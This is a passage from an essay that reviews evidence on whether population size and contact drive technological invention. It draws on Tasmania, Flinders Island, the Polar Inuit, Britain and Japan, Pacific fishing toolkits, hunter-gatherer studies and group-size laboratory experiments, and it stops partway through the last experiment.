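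People often use the Tasmanian case to argue both that small, isolated populations lose techniques and that larger populations invent faster and faster. Henrich's model supports the first claim for skills that are hard enough to copy, but it gives much less support to the second.

In the model, a larger pool does improve a skill faster, and Henrich suggests that this might explain bursts of invention elsewhere. But the effect weakens quickly as the pool grows. For a skill with a ratio of 7, going from 1,000 learners to a million makes improvement about 15 times as fast. Going from a million to a billion does not even double it. In Kremer's simplest research equation, each of these steps would make invention 1,000 times as fast. (The units of skill are arbitrary, so these figures are not growth rates of technology.)

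Better skills don't feed more people in Henrich's model either. If the number of learners is constant, skill rises by the same amount each generation. Mesoudi points out that even this steady rise is unrealistic, because skills should become harder to copy as they become more complex. Improvement would then stop once the skill was as complex as the population could sustain.

Other models include the missing feedback from technology to population. In *Greater than the sum of its parts*, people combine existing inventions into new ones, some of which let the land support more people. Small differences in population then have disproportionately large effects on how many techniques people have. This result is closer to Kremer's argument, but it comes from added assumptions about invention and food that nothing found in Tasmania tests.

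The loss of skills also makes it harder to use Tasmania as evidence for Kremer's theory. If Tasmanians lost skills that mainlanders kept, the gap between them would have grown even without any new inventions on the mainland.

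## Contact lost and contact restored: Flinders Island, the Polar Inuit, Britain and Japan

People lived on Flinders Island for about 5,000 years after the rising sea cut it off from Tasmania, and then they disappeared. Kremer takes this as a sign of "possible technological regress". He suggests in a footnote that techniques may be lost over time unless people keep inventing. A small enough population could then lose techniques faster than it replaced them, and shrink until nobody was left. But he gives no evidence about the islanders' tools, and a very small group can die out for many other reasons.

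### Flinders and Kangaroo Islands

Both of Kremer's areas for Flinders Island, 680 and 6,800 square kilometres, are wrong. According to the website Australia: The Land Where Time Began, the island covers about 1,300 square kilometres. It is still by far the smallest of his five regions. Jones calculated that one person in Tasmania needed about 20 square kilometres of land or 2 kilometres of coast. At that rate, the land of Flinders Island could have fed about 65 people, and its shore some more. Jones thought that all the large islands between Tasmania and the mainland could together have supported 300 to 500 people.

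Early European explorers were puzzled to find nobody on Flinders Island, which looked able to support people. In the 1970s archaeologists discovered heaps of discarded shells there, the most recent about 4,500 years old. Either people had come by boat and later stopped coming, or a stranded group had died out. Sim settled the question in *The archaeology of isolation?* by surveying the smaller islands nearby, which people with boats would also have used. The surveys indicated that people in the area had no boats. Excavations on two of these islands showed that people had lived in the area since at least 23,000 years ago and had left each place as the sea rose around it, until one group remained on the high ground that became Flinders Island.

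Sim's evidence shows that a group stayed on Flinders Island and lasted for about 200 generations, so if isolation was wearing down the islanders' skills, it did so very slowly. Jones had argued in 1978 that nobody stayed behind. He thought people left each island when the crossing became dangerous, because they did not want to split up their tribe. He said the islands had "plenty of calories but not enough bits", meaning that too few people would have lived there to keep up a culture. He compared an isolated society to a closed physical system, which can only become more disordered.

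The Flinders Islanders could have died out without losing any skills. If a group of about a hundred people had a 1 in 200 chance in each generation of dying out from a drought, a fire or bad luck with births, its chance of lasting 200 generations would be only 37 percent.

Drought is a plausible explanation for why people disappeared from Flinders Island, but the dates do not fit it closely. Sim notes that they disappeared at about the time El Niño began to bring droughts and fires to southeastern Australia. McWethy, Haberle and colleagues, who studied pollen and charcoal in mud from two of the island's wetlands in *Aboriginal impacts on fire and vegetation on a Tasmanian island*, also think a drier climate contributed. However, they place the end of settlement in the period when rainfall and temperature were at their highest since the ice age, and the drying came mostly afterwards.

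Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, is about three times as large as Flinders Island and may be a second example. The sea cut it off about 9,500 years ago, according to Lampert's *The great Kartan mystery*, and Europeans found it empty in 1802. Lampert dated the last signs of people to about 4,000 years ago. Walshe (2014) adds that nobody has found dingo fossils on the island, which suggests that people had gone before dingoes spread across the mainland. Lampert thought the islanders had probably died out, but could not rule out that they had left by boat for the mainland, about 13 kilometres away.

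Newer evidence makes it more likely that people left Kangaroo Island rather than died out there. Adelaide University's *Ancient sediments on Kangaroo Island show climate change drove fire activity* (2026) reports that the last reliable evidence of people is at least 5,000 years old, and that Aboriginal oral histories describe people leaving. A University of Wollongong article by the same researchers dates that evidence to between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago. Fires then stayed rare for another 3,000 years, probably because the climate was fairly wet, so drought is unlikely to have ended settlement there.

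That leaves Flinders Island as a single case. It shows that a group of this size may not survive indefinitely, but it gives almost no evidence about how fast people invent. Kremer thought that such "paths to extinction" mattered little for the world as a whole.

### How the Polar Inuit lost the kayak and got it back

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwest Greenland are the world's northernmost indigenous people. Their ancestors arrived in the thirteenth century with dog sledges, kayaks, large skin boats and whaling harpoons. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) recounts that when the British naval officer John Ross met the Inughuit in 1818, they believed they were alone in the universe. By then they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (pronged fishing spears).

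These losses made life much harder. Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 10* explains that without boats the Inughuit had to stay on land in summer and live on food they had stored in spring. Without bows they could not hunt caribou.

The Inughuit already lacked these things in 1818. That rules out the popular explanation that an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make them. Hastrup and colleagues connect epidemics only with a later decline, from about 140 people in the 1850s to about 100 in the early 1860s. An earlier, unrecorded epidemic is possible, but there is no need to assume one.

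*Life around the North Water ecosystem* describes a more gradual process. The climate cooled, and people stopped hunting bowhead whales and using large boats for whaling. Later, after a period of isolation in which the population shrank, the Inughuit also stopped building kayaks and other things that required wood. This account puts the end of open-water hunting well before the nineteenth century, but *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) puts it later. The paper reports a surprisingly recent radiocarbon date for antler pieces from a kayak discovered in 1921, and concludes that local people used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. If so, the Inughuit may have lost the skill only a few generations before Ross arrived.

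The Inughuit regained the kayak from migrants led by a fugitive named Qillarsuaq. *Living in an oasis* says that he left southern Baffin Island, in Canada, after a killing in the early 1840s, and fled further north after committing a second. The Canadian Encyclopedia says that he and 50 followers crossed Lancaster Sound by dogsled and spent several years on Devon Island. In 1853 they met a British officer there, whose Greenlandic interpreter probably told them about the Inughuit. Qillarsuaq reached northwest Greenland in the early 1860s and left about six years later. Hastrup and colleagues count some 16 people from Baffin Island who taught the Inughuit to make and use kayaks, bows and leisters again.

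The Inughuit are the clearest known case of a people losing important techniques in isolation and regaining them through contact. They are better evidence than the Tasmanians in one respect. Archaeologists still argue about whether Tasmanians gave up fishing by choice, but the Inughuit took up the kayak again once somebody showed them how, so a lack of usefulness was probably not why they had stopped using it.

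The main alternative explanation is a lack of wood. Little driftwood reaches the area, so the Inughuit might have been unable to build kayaks until European ships began to supply wood and iron in 1818. But bows and fish spears need far less wood than a boat, and the ships had been visiting for more than forty years before the migrants arrived without the kayak returning. Its return seems to have required people who already had the skill and stayed long enough to teach it.

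Population size alone does not explain the case well either. In Henrich's model, about 100 people would be far too few to maintain a difficult craft, yet the Inughuit kept the kayak after the migrants left, when they still numbered in the low hundreds. They may have kept it because they were no longer isolated by then.

### Did Britain and Japan fall behind?

Kremer also uses Britain and Japan as examples, although neither was ever as isolated as Tasmania. He says both fell behind after the sea cut them off, and that migrants later brought better techniques. His source was the 1987 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and archaeologists have learned a great deal since then.

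His account of Britain holds up fairly well. The sea separated Britain from the Continent between about 6200 and 5500 BC. Farming began there around 4000 BC, about a thousand years after it had reached the other side of the Channel. Metalworking followed around 2400 BC, long after it had begun in much of Europe. Ancient DNA confirms that migrants brought both. Most of the ancestry of Britain's first farmers came from the Continent, and within a few centuries of the first metalworking, further migrants had replaced about 90 percent of the local gene pool. So Britain caught up mostly because other people moved in with their own techniques, not because the descendants of the earlier inhabitants learned them.

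It is less clear that the sea caused the delay. Foragers in Denmark lived near farmers for about a thousand years with no sea between them, yet farming began there around 4000 BC, as in Britain. There is also no sign that people in that part of the Continent were ahead because they invented more, since their farming had also come from southwest Asia. Once in contact, Britain did not stay behind for long. Local tin helped its smiths make most of their metal tools from tin bronze by about 2000 BC, earlier than smiths in much of Europe.

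Kremer's picture of Japan is much less accurate. He describes its early inhabitants as "very primitive" people who lived in pits or caves and left no objects of bone or horn. He then moves straight to the later migrants, leaving out the Jomon, foragers who lived in Japan for more than 10,000 years. People there were making pottery about 16,500 years ago, more than 7,000 years before anyone in southwest Asia. Only a few sites, mainly in China, have older pots. The "pits" of the Jomon period were the sunken floors of timber-framed houses with thatched roofs, some of them in large villages. Japan's acidic soil destroys bone, but archaeologists have found many Jomon bone and antler fish hooks, harpoons and needles in places where heaps of shells protected them.

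Even the people before the Jomon were not technologically backward. Jones wrote in 1978 that ground-edge axes from Japan were about as old as the 23,000-year-old ones from Arnhem Land. Axes found in Japan since then are more than 30,000 years old and are among the oldest in the world.

Pottery first appeared in Japan while the seas were still low, and the idea may have come from the mainland, so it doesn't show that isolation made the Jomon inventive. Kremer is also right about farming and metals. Migrants from the Korean peninsula brought wet-rice farming and metal tools in the first millennium BC, thousands of years after people in China began growing rice. Japan fell behind in the techniques that mattered most for population growth, though not in everything.

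The Jomon are another people whose population density is a poor measure of their technology. A widely used estimate puts their number at about 260,000 around 2500 BC, or about 0.9 people per square kilometre, excluding the northern island of Hokkaido. That is more than twice the density Kremer gives for the Americas in 1500, although the Jomon had no metal, writing or cities. Plentiful fish, nuts and game probably explain much of the difference.

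### Studies in which isolation helped

Two statistical studies suggest that some isolation may have been good for development. In *Isolation and Development*, Ashraf, Galor and Özak (2009) measured how long it would take to travel overland between each country's capital and every square kilometre of the Old World. The average is 5.5 weeks for Georgia, the least isolated country, 7.5 for China and 12.1 for Malaysia, the most isolated. The study covers Europe, Asia and North Africa.

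The more isolated countries did better. Each extra week of average travel went with a population density in 1500 that was 25 percent higher before adjusting for other factors, and 38 percent higher after adjusting for when farming began, the amount of arable land, distance to the most advanced cities and other factors. The corresponding adjusted figure for income per person in 2000 was 39 percent. Being far from the nearest advanced city was still a disadvantage. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that people in remote places had to invent more for themselves and suffered fewer raids, and that this created a lasting culture of innovation.

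The estimate is surprisingly large. If it held across the whole range of isolation, Malaysia would have been about eight times as densely populated as Georgia, other things equal. The researchers report signs that the benefit shrinks as isolation increases, which makes such a large gap less likely.

A more serious problem is that the index scores countries near the middle of the landmass as connected and those near the edges as isolated, so anything else that favoured the edges, such as rainfall or distance from mounted raiders, could produce the same result. The index also leaves out travel by ship, which had linked the coasts of Asia and the Mediterranean long before 1500. By then Malaysia was on one of the world's busiest trade routes.

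Özak (2016), in *Distance to the Pre-industrial Technological Frontier and Economic Development*, looked instead at travel time to the most advanced region of the day. In the Old World in 1500, technology was least advanced in countries about 6.4 weeks from that region, and more advanced in countries closer or further away. Özak's explanation is that nearby societies could easily copy from the leader, while distant ones had to adapt what they copied or invent their own techniques. Societies in the middle gained less from copying than nearby ones and had less reason to invent than distant ones.

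The most advanced region changed over time, so Özak could compare the same country at different distances from it. He found a similar pattern in population density between AD 1 and 1800. Each extra century a country had spent beyond the worst distance went with 7 percent higher income per person today, 18 percent more patents per person and 19 percent more new firms. Ten such centuries would roughly double income and multiply patents by five, which seems a large effect for distances that mattered most before steam power.

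The design is stronger than the earlier study's, because fixed features of a country, such as its soil, cannot explain changes in its position. But Özak fitted a quadratic curve, which always has a turning point, and where that point falls depends heavily on a few remote countries. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so they are not fully independent observations. Patents and new firms are indirect evidence of a culture that supposedly formed centuries earlier.

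Neither study contradicts the evidence from Tasmania or the Inughuit. A country six or ten weeks from the leader still had neighbours, trade and often millions of inhabitants. The results concern partial isolation within the world's largest connected population, and they don't suggest that a few thousand people would benefit from having no contact at all. Researchers have also recreated partial isolation with small groups in the laboratory.

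### Where inventions came from, and who gained

If every person is equally likely to invent something, a region's share of the world's inventions should roughly match its share of the world's people. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds. They used language models to find 54,079 technological innovations in English Wikipedia, ranging from the earliest hunting weapons to inventions of 1999, and to record when and where each first worked.

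Invention has been far more concentrated than population. For almost all of human history, a single continent accounted for more than half of the recorded innovations. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than 10 percent of the world's people accounted for half. The centre of invention also moved from Africa to the Near East and Asia, then to Europe in Greek and Roman times, to East Asia, back to Europe, and then to the United States. Britain led during the Industrial Revolution, but its rate of innovation per person has stagnated since.

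English Wikipedia may exaggerate the contribution of English-speaking countries. Buera and colleagues compared their counts with patent data for the late twentieth century and found no strong bias of this kind, so the modern pattern is more reliable than the early one. Patent data from that period can't show how many inventions from medieval China or West Africa are missing from the counts, and missing records would make early invention look more concentrated than it was.

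This is evidence against using a country's population to predict its inventions. Among 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 1999, population and income explained little of the difference in innovation per person. It is weaker evidence against Kremer's theory, which concerns regions with no contact, and he accepted that inventiveness per person can vary greatly between countries over shorter periods. If these differences were as large in prehistory, though, they could have outweighed a twofold difference in land area like the one between the Old World and the Americas. Countries with a large lead in invention also did not always keep it.

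Countries could grow rich without inventing much themselves. Income per person rose about elevenfold in Japan and sixfold in China between 1950 and 2000, though both countries produced only modest numbers of innovations. Buera and colleagues found that other countries grew faster in the ten years after the leading country produced more innovations. This link was stronger after 1900 than before, while the link between a country's own innovations and its later growth became weaker. The poorest countries gained less than the richest, even after allowing for their distance from the leader.

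These are correlations, and the leader's rate of innovation in a given decade is the same for every follower. Anything else that raised growth worldwide in that decade, such as freer trade, could look like a benefit of the leader's inventions. Buera and colleagues also built a model to estimate why countries differed in output and innovation. In the model, barriers that delayed the use of foreign ideas account for nearly nine tenths of the differences in output per person in 1900. Barriers that kept researchers from building on foreign ideas mattered more for innovation, accounting for about half of the differences between countries by the twentieth century.

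## Pacific islands and the toolkits of foraging peoples

Five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from that of their other differences. The Old World had more people than the Americas but also better crops and more domesticable animals, and Tasmania had fewer people than mainland Australia but also a colder climate. Researchers have therefore counted the tools of many smaller societies and checked whether those with more people had more tools, or more complicated ones. They found that link among Pacific islanders and other farming peoples, but most studies of hunter-gatherers have not.

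### Fishing tools on ten Pacific islands

Two earlier tests had found no effect of population on tools. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, pointed out that both tests used peoples on continents and had no data on their contact with neighbours. Islands make it easier to tell who could learn from whom. Kline and Boyd collected records of the equipment that ten island peoples used to get food from the sea around the time Europeans arrived. They counted the kinds of tool and the parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16.

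| Island group | Population | Contact with other islands | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool | Kinds of tool expected from population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 | 20 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 | 25 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 | 27 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 | 30 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 | 31 |
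| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 | 32 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 | 35 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 | 38 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 | 81 |

The last column comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of population and of the number of tools, which gives:

kinds of tool are proportional to P^0.27

An exponent of 0.27 means that a population ten times as large has about 1.9 times as many kinds of tool, and one twice as large has about 20 percent more. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only 5.5 times as many kinds of tool. Larger populations also had more complicated tools, with about 29 percent more parts on average for each tenfold increase in population.

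Population accounts for about 65 percent of the variation in the number of kinds of tool, on this logarithmic scale. With only ten cases, the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.43, so ten times as many people might have anywhere from 1.3 to 2.7 times as many kinds of tool. The result does not depend on Hawaii, which has by far the largest population. Without Hawaii, the exponent rises to 0.34 but is even less certain.

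Contact seems to have helped too. Four of the five high-contact groups had more kinds of tool than their population would suggest, and four of the five low-contact groups had fewer. After allowing for population, high contact goes with about 29 percent more kinds of tool, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The Trobriand Islanders are the clearest exception. They had plenty of contact and 8,000 people but only 19 kinds of tool, while Yap had 43 with fewer people.

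Technology might also explain population, since better fishing tools could have fed more people. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the pattern, because the islands differ so much in size. Tikopia, with about 5 square kilometres of land, had about 300 people per square kilometre. Hawaii had fewer than 20 people per square kilometre but more than three times as many kinds of tool as Tikopia. Its population was large mostly because it has a lot of land. But a larger island group may also have more varied coasts and more kinds of fish, and so more uses for different tools. Kremer's comparison has the same difficulty with larger continents.

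*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar link among 40 small-scale farming and herding peoples. Population explained 27 percent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tools they had, and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of food shortage made no significant difference.

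### Hunter-gatherers and the risk of food shortage

The archaeologist Mark Collard has also published several studies of hunter-gatherers, with different results. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population against at least one other explanation. Two of them, one on Pacific islanders and one on farmers and herders, supported population. The other six found no link with population after allowing for other factors. In four of those six, only measures of environmental risk predicted how complex a people's tools were, and in a fifth, both risk and mobility did.

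These results fit Read's explanation for Tasmania's simple tools, that foragers need elaborate equipment only where the food supply is risky and they cannot easily move elsewhere. Read and Andersson report that hunter-gatherers' tools in general follow this pattern. They also think that complex technology allows larger populations more than larger populations lead to complex technology.

Risk is not a general explanation either, since it did not predict the tools of farmers and herders. Vaesen and his co-authors accept this, and think several factors probably act together.

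### Census numbers and effective population

In theory, the relevant population size is the number of people who learn from one another. Because this is hard to measure, researchers on both sides have mostly used census numbers instead, as *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) points out. A census number is a reasonable substitute on a remote island, but it can be very misleading for a small group surrounded by others with the same language and customs.

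Joseph Henrich's model of skill loss in Tasmania started much of this research. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply to Vaesen, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argue mainly that the hunter-gatherer studies divided connected peoples into separate cases. One dataset treats nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups in western North America as independent societies, although Shoshone groups married one another and held rituals together. It also separates the Hupa, Karok and Yurok of northern California, who used the same shell money. Baskets and bows had spread widely across the region, so looking for an effect of population on the number of kinds of tool there is rather like looking for one among American cities.

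The census numbers are also unreliable. Most of the negative studies took them from a compilation by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Henrich and his co-authors compared it with a review that kept only the better-documented counts, and the two agreed for just one of 15 peoples. Binford gives 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts, and the review gives 3,900. Errors of this size make a real effect hard to detect.

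Collard argues that census numbers can't be useless, because they did reveal an effect among farmers and herders. But the peoples in that study ranged from a few thousand members to tens of millions, and most were distinct societies whose members married among themselves. The hunter-gatherer groups ranged only from about a hundred people to a few thousand. If the effect is as weak as it was in the Pacific, a tenfold difference in population would less than double the number of tools, and differences in climate or food could easily hide an increase that small.

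Henrich's criticism therefore seems right, and it makes the negative studies much less damaging to his theory, though they still do not support it. If contact can explain away every negative result, the theory cannot be tested on hunter-gatherers. A fair test would need a set of foraging peoples whose contact with one another researchers have measured.

### Do the models and the evidence hold up?

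Vaesen and his co-authors also criticised Henrich's assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. If people copy only their parents, or do whatever most people do, a larger population is no more skilled than a smaller one. Several field studies suggest that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents.

Henrich and colleagues reply, convincingly, that learning only from parents is an extreme case, and that population matters again as soon as learners sometimes copy someone better. They think people usually learn the basics from a parent and later copy someone more successful. The Aka of central Africa, for example, told researchers they had learned most skills from their parents. But the same study reported that young men learned to hunt elephants from great hunters, and the Aka had recently adopted the crossbow, which must have come from outside the family at some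 point.

Earlier tests of Henrich's model lacked evidence about how hard a real craft is to copy. The anthropologist Adrian Bell has since provided some by studying women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Their results followed the lopsided distribution that Henrich had assumed, and Bell's estimates implied that the skill could decay if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had already lost the technique once and had to reconstruct it from an old piece in a museum. But they lost it after Europeans arrived, when Tonga was becoming less isolated, so a shortage of people to learn from is not an obvious explanation.

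It is less clear what happens when skills decline. Vaesen and his co-authors imagine people who catch 100 fish a day with nets, and then 90 after a disease kills some of the best fishers. They could keep using nets, since there are fewer mouths to feed, or practise more. Henrich and his co-authors answer that many tools don't fail gradually. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows become useless rather than 10 percent worse, and nobody has any reason to remember how to make arrows. Each description must be true of some tools, so a smaller population could lose some techniques completely and keep slightly worse versions of others.

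Tasmania remains weak evidence for Henrich's argument. Vaesen and his co-authors argue that the baskets and canoes Tasmanians went on making were harder to produce than the bone points they gave up. Collard and colleagues also reject Henrich's claim that mainland Australians had hundreds more kinds of tool than Tasmanians. Researchers have counted the toolkits of only four Aboriginal peoples, and none had hundreds of tools. The gap between Tasmania and the mainland was therefore probably smaller than Henrich's widely repeated comparison suggests. In his reply, Henrich deferred the subject of Tasmania to a separate paper.

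The other disputed case is much older. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas proposed that art, projectile weapons and other signs of modern behaviour appeared in each part of the world when its population became dense enough. They estimated past populations from genetic data. A later genetic study put Europe's population at a historic low when these signs appeared there. In South Africa, archaeologists used the size of discarded shellfish as a rough guide to population, since heavy gathering leaves fewer large ones. They found no change in size that could explain why complex behaviour came and went during the Middle Stone Age. Population estimates this far back seem too uncertain to support either side.

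Henrich and his co-authors also dispute the count of two studies that support an effect of population and six that don't. They say that three of the six used the same or very similar data, and that another did not test anything. By their count, three independent studies are against the effect and two support it. They add several kinds of evidence that Vaesen left out, including laboratory experiments and research on languages. In Polynesia, languages with more speakers gained new words faster and lost existing words more slowly.

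### Specialists

Larger societies usually have more specialists, such as potters and blacksmiths, who can master difficult techniques because they practise one craft all day. Vaesen and colleagues argue that this alone could explain why larger farming societies have more complex tools. Neither of the two studies that found a link between population size and tool complexity controlled for specialisation.

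Henrich and his co-authors see specialisation as part of the same process. Large, well-connected populations build up more skills and knowledge, and people specialise once there is too much for one person to learn. In their example from the Levant, a few potters in the fifth millennium BC shaped pots on a wheel for the local elite. When the elite lost power, the potters' trade collapsed and the technique disappeared, although it was more efficient than working by hand. The technique was lost the same way again in the third millennium BC, and it lasted only once many more potters knew it.

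This example suggests that the number of people who know a craft can matter more than the size of the society around them. A large population could invent more because it has more specialists or because it has more exceptional learners. The reason matters little for Kremer's argument but a great deal for Henrich's model, which depends on exceptional learners.

Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, distinguish a strong version of Henrich's theory, in which population is the main cause of complex culture, from a weak version in which it is one cause among several. They consider the strong version untenable and think the weak one may be correct. Henrich and his co-authors say that nobody expects population to be the only thing that matters, so the two sides are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. They still disagree mainly about whether the hunter-gatherer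 studies tested the theory at all.

### Military technology

*Rise of the War Machines* (Peter Turchin and colleagues, 2021) traced the spread of important military technologies in larger, preindustrial societies over almost 10,000 years. World population, connections between regions and earlier breakthroughs such as ironworking and horse riding predicted changes in military technology. The population and territory of individual states had little effect.

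One would expect this if states copied one another's weapons, since each could then draw on inventions from far beyond its borders. War also gives people an unusually strong reason to copy, so the result may not apply to farming or crafts. The link with world population is less informative than it looks, because world population grew over most of this period. Anything else that built up over time, such as trade or the number of states, would tend to rise with it.

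### How large is the effect?

Even the studies that support a population effect don't suggest that doubling a population doubles its technology. In the Pacific, populations twice as large had about 20 percent more kinds of fishing tool. The figures for farmers and herders show how closely tools follow population, but not how much a doubling adds. Modern cities are an exception. Henrich and his co-authors cite research that finds patents rise more than proportionally with a city's population. But inventive people move to large cities, which makes it hard to tell how much size itself contributes.

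Population size also affects the number of tools in two ways. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* explains that a larger group has more people to invent tools and is less likely to lose a tool, because more people know how to make it. The island data can't separate these effects, so they don't measure how much faster a larger population invents.

A weak effect can still compound. In the research equation, if φ is below 1 and societies have been inventing for the same length of time, their technology eventually becomes proportional to P^(λ/(1−φ)). Two isolated regions keep diverging if this exponent is greater than land's share of output.

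If the number of fishing tools were a good measure of technology, the exponent would be 0.27. That is slightly below one third, Kremer's main estimate of land's share, so the gap between regions would eventually stop widening. But it is well above one tenth, the share in his alternative version, which would make the gap grow without limit. The exponent's plausible range, 0.11 to 0.43, includes values on both sides of one third, so it would not settle the question even if land's share really was one third. The measure is also crude, since having twice as many kinds of fish hook does not mean catching twice as many fish. Settlers also brought tools to every island, which probably made the islands more alike than if each people had started from nothing.

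## Laboratory groups of different sizes

By randomly assigning people to larger and smaller groups, researchers can separate the effect of group size from the effects of land, climate and history. Most such experiments have found that larger groups are better at preserving and improving a technique. But larger groups had no advantage in two experiments with paper planes, and in another, groups invented more when their members spent some time apart.

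### Arrowheads, fishing nets and totem poles

Maxime Derex and colleagues published the best-known experiment in the journal *Nature* in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After watching a video demonstration, each student played 15 rounds of a computer game. In each round he drew either a simple arrowhead or a complex fishing net, and the game scored it by how much food it would catch. Players then saw their group members' scores and could copy a design.

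According to a summary in Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (2014), only the groups of 8 and 16 improved the arrowheads and kept the nets up to standard. The groups of 16 did about as well as the groups of 8, perhaps because the benefit of size tapers off or because the task was too easy to show a further benefit. Derex and Brand, in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales*, advise giving larger groups harder tasks, because otherwise the groups' performance levels off before the experiment ends.

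Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. A group kept the net if at least one member was still drawing it at the end, which is much more likely among 16 people than among two. They argued that, after allowing for this, people in larger groups were less able to make nets.

*Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimates that a person playing alone would have an 80 percent chance of drawing an arrowhead in the last round. If group members chose independently, both members of a pair would draw arrowheads 64 percent of the time, but all 16 members of the largest groups would do so only 3 percent of the time. The results were close to these predictions. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to draw nets, but the difference could be due to chance.

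Nets therefore seem to have survived in larger groups mainly because more people could keep drawing them. A large population would protect a craft in the same way, so the result still supports an effect of size, but it doesn't show that each person learns better in a larger group.

A later experiment with a different task found an effect of group size. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024), Derex, Edmiston and colleagues had players combine simple items into tools and use the tools to build virtual totem poles. They compared 53 groups of two with 38 groups of four, and the groups of four scored higher after 25 minutes. Players could look up one another's recipes at any time, but Derex and colleagues note that people in groups can still waste time on problems somebody else is solving. In the research equation, this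 duplication puts λ below 1. The scores in these games are not rates of invention, though, so they can't give a value for λ.

### One teacher or several

In other experiments, participants pass a skill along a chain, with each generation learning from the one before. *Data from: Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2021) describes two such experiments, first published in 2014. In one, beginners learned to use image-editing software, and each could learn from either one or five members of the previous generation. Over ten generations, performance kept improving when participants had five teachers but not when they had one.

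In the other experiment, the researchers first trained people to tie a complicated knot. Learners lost the skill faster with one teacher than with five. This is the closest laboratory parallel to Henrich's account of Tasmania. Kempe and Mesoudi report that participants with five teachers mostly copied the most successful one, as Henrich's model assumes.

Learners can also benefit from several teachers by combining what each of them knows. Kempe and Mesoudi gave 80 students 12 minutes each to complete as much as they could of a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle without a reference picture. After the first generation, students could see the unfinished puzzles of either one or three predecessors. Over four generations, the number of connected pieces rose only in the chains with three people per generation. There were only five chains of each kind, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

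### Why larger groups did not fold better planes

Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, arranged 300 people in chains of ten. Each person observed one, two or three others for five minutes and then had five minutes to fold a paper plane that would fly as far as possible. The planes improved along the chains in which people observed one or two others, but showed no clear improvement when people observed three.

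Caldwell and Millen had expected the opposite and attributed the result to their timetable. To give everyone the same time to build, they had to replace a member of the largest groups every 100 seconds, so people may not have had time to study any one design.

Nicolas Fay and colleagues removed this problem in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. They gave 543 students a minute and a half with each plane and told them how far it had flown.

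| What each person studied | Change in flight distance over eight generations |
|---|---|
| Their own previous plane | 1.38 m further |
| One other person's plane | 1.21 m further |
| Two other people's planes | 0.22 m further |
| Four other people's planes | 0.23 m shorter |

The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from no change. The larger groups started with better examples to copy, since the best of four first attempts usually flew further than a single attempt. But people who saw more planes copied them less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that four designs were too many to remember, and that some people may have mixed them. Unlike in a jigsaw, where every correct piece helps, a combination of two good plane designs can fly worse than either, as Kempe and Mesoudi point out.

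Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, object that Fay's students could not choose whom to learn from. The students had to study every plane in random order, so a student who saw the best plane first had to look at three others before folding anything. Outside the laboratory, people can return to the best teacher and ignore the rest.

This objection seems right, but it means that a larger population helps only if people can find the best example and spend enough time on it. Fay and colleagues make a similar point about experiments on language. When people in larger groups communicated with one partner at a time, they developed more efficient ways of communicating, which newcomers found easier to learn.

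Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments by four research groups that support an effect of group size. Most differ from Henrich's model, for example by letting people combine several teachers' ideas, so they are better evidence that size can help than that Henrich's explanation is right.

### Groups that work apart and then share

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested whether groups do best when everyone can learn from everyone else, as one might expect if people benefit from having more people to learn from. In the experiment, 144 students in groups of six tried to cure a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Of the 56 possible mixtures of the six starting ingredients, two gave players a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Further discoveries led from A1 to A2 and then A3, and from B1 to B2 and then B3. Players needed both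 A3 and B3 to get beyond the third level.

In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures and scores after each of the 72 trials. Each of the other groups began as three separate pairs. After 36 trials, players began visiting other pairs, and each player made one visit lasting three trials.

| Share of groups that discovered | Full contact | Separate pairs, then visits |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
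| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

In fully connected groups, everyone followed the same path, because when somebody found a useful new ingredient, other players usually adopted it within two trials. Going back to explore the other path would then have lowered their scores for a while, which discouraged them from trying. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 trials.

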